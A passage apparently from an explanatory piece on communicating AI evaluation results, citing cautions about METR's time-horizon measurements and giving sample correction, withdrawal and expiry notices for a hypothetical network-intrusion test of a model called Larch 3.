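Readers sometimes draw the wrong conclusions from correct figures. In January 2026, a lead author of the time-horizon paper wrote for METR that many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions the evidence did not fully support. Outsiders can also correct a method. Fithian's alternative estimates were better than METR's at predicting results left out of the calculation, and Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with every horizon.

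For Larch 3, the evaluator can draft her notices before she needs them:

| What happens | Notice at the top of the report |
|---|---|
| Two networks turn out to have been unreachable | Corrected 3 December 2026. We removed two faulty networks. The result is now 0 of 38 and the upper bound rises from 7.2 to 7.6 percent. Our conclusion has not changed. |
| Another team reruns the test with a better scaffold and breaks into one network | Withdrawn 12 January 2027. The upper bound is now 11.3 percent, so we no longer report Larch 3 as below the threshold. The original result still holds for the original set-up. |
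| The developer releases Larch 4 | This finding does not cover Larch 4, which we have not tested. |
| Nobody retests by the expiry date | Expired 16 April 2027. We have no newer result. Expiry is not evidence that the model can do this. |

The original text should stay online below the notice, so that people who cited it can see what changed. The evaluator should also write to those who relied on the finding, starting with the developer, since a safeguard decision may depend on it. She can't reach everyone who saw the headline, but they can at least see from its date how old the result is.
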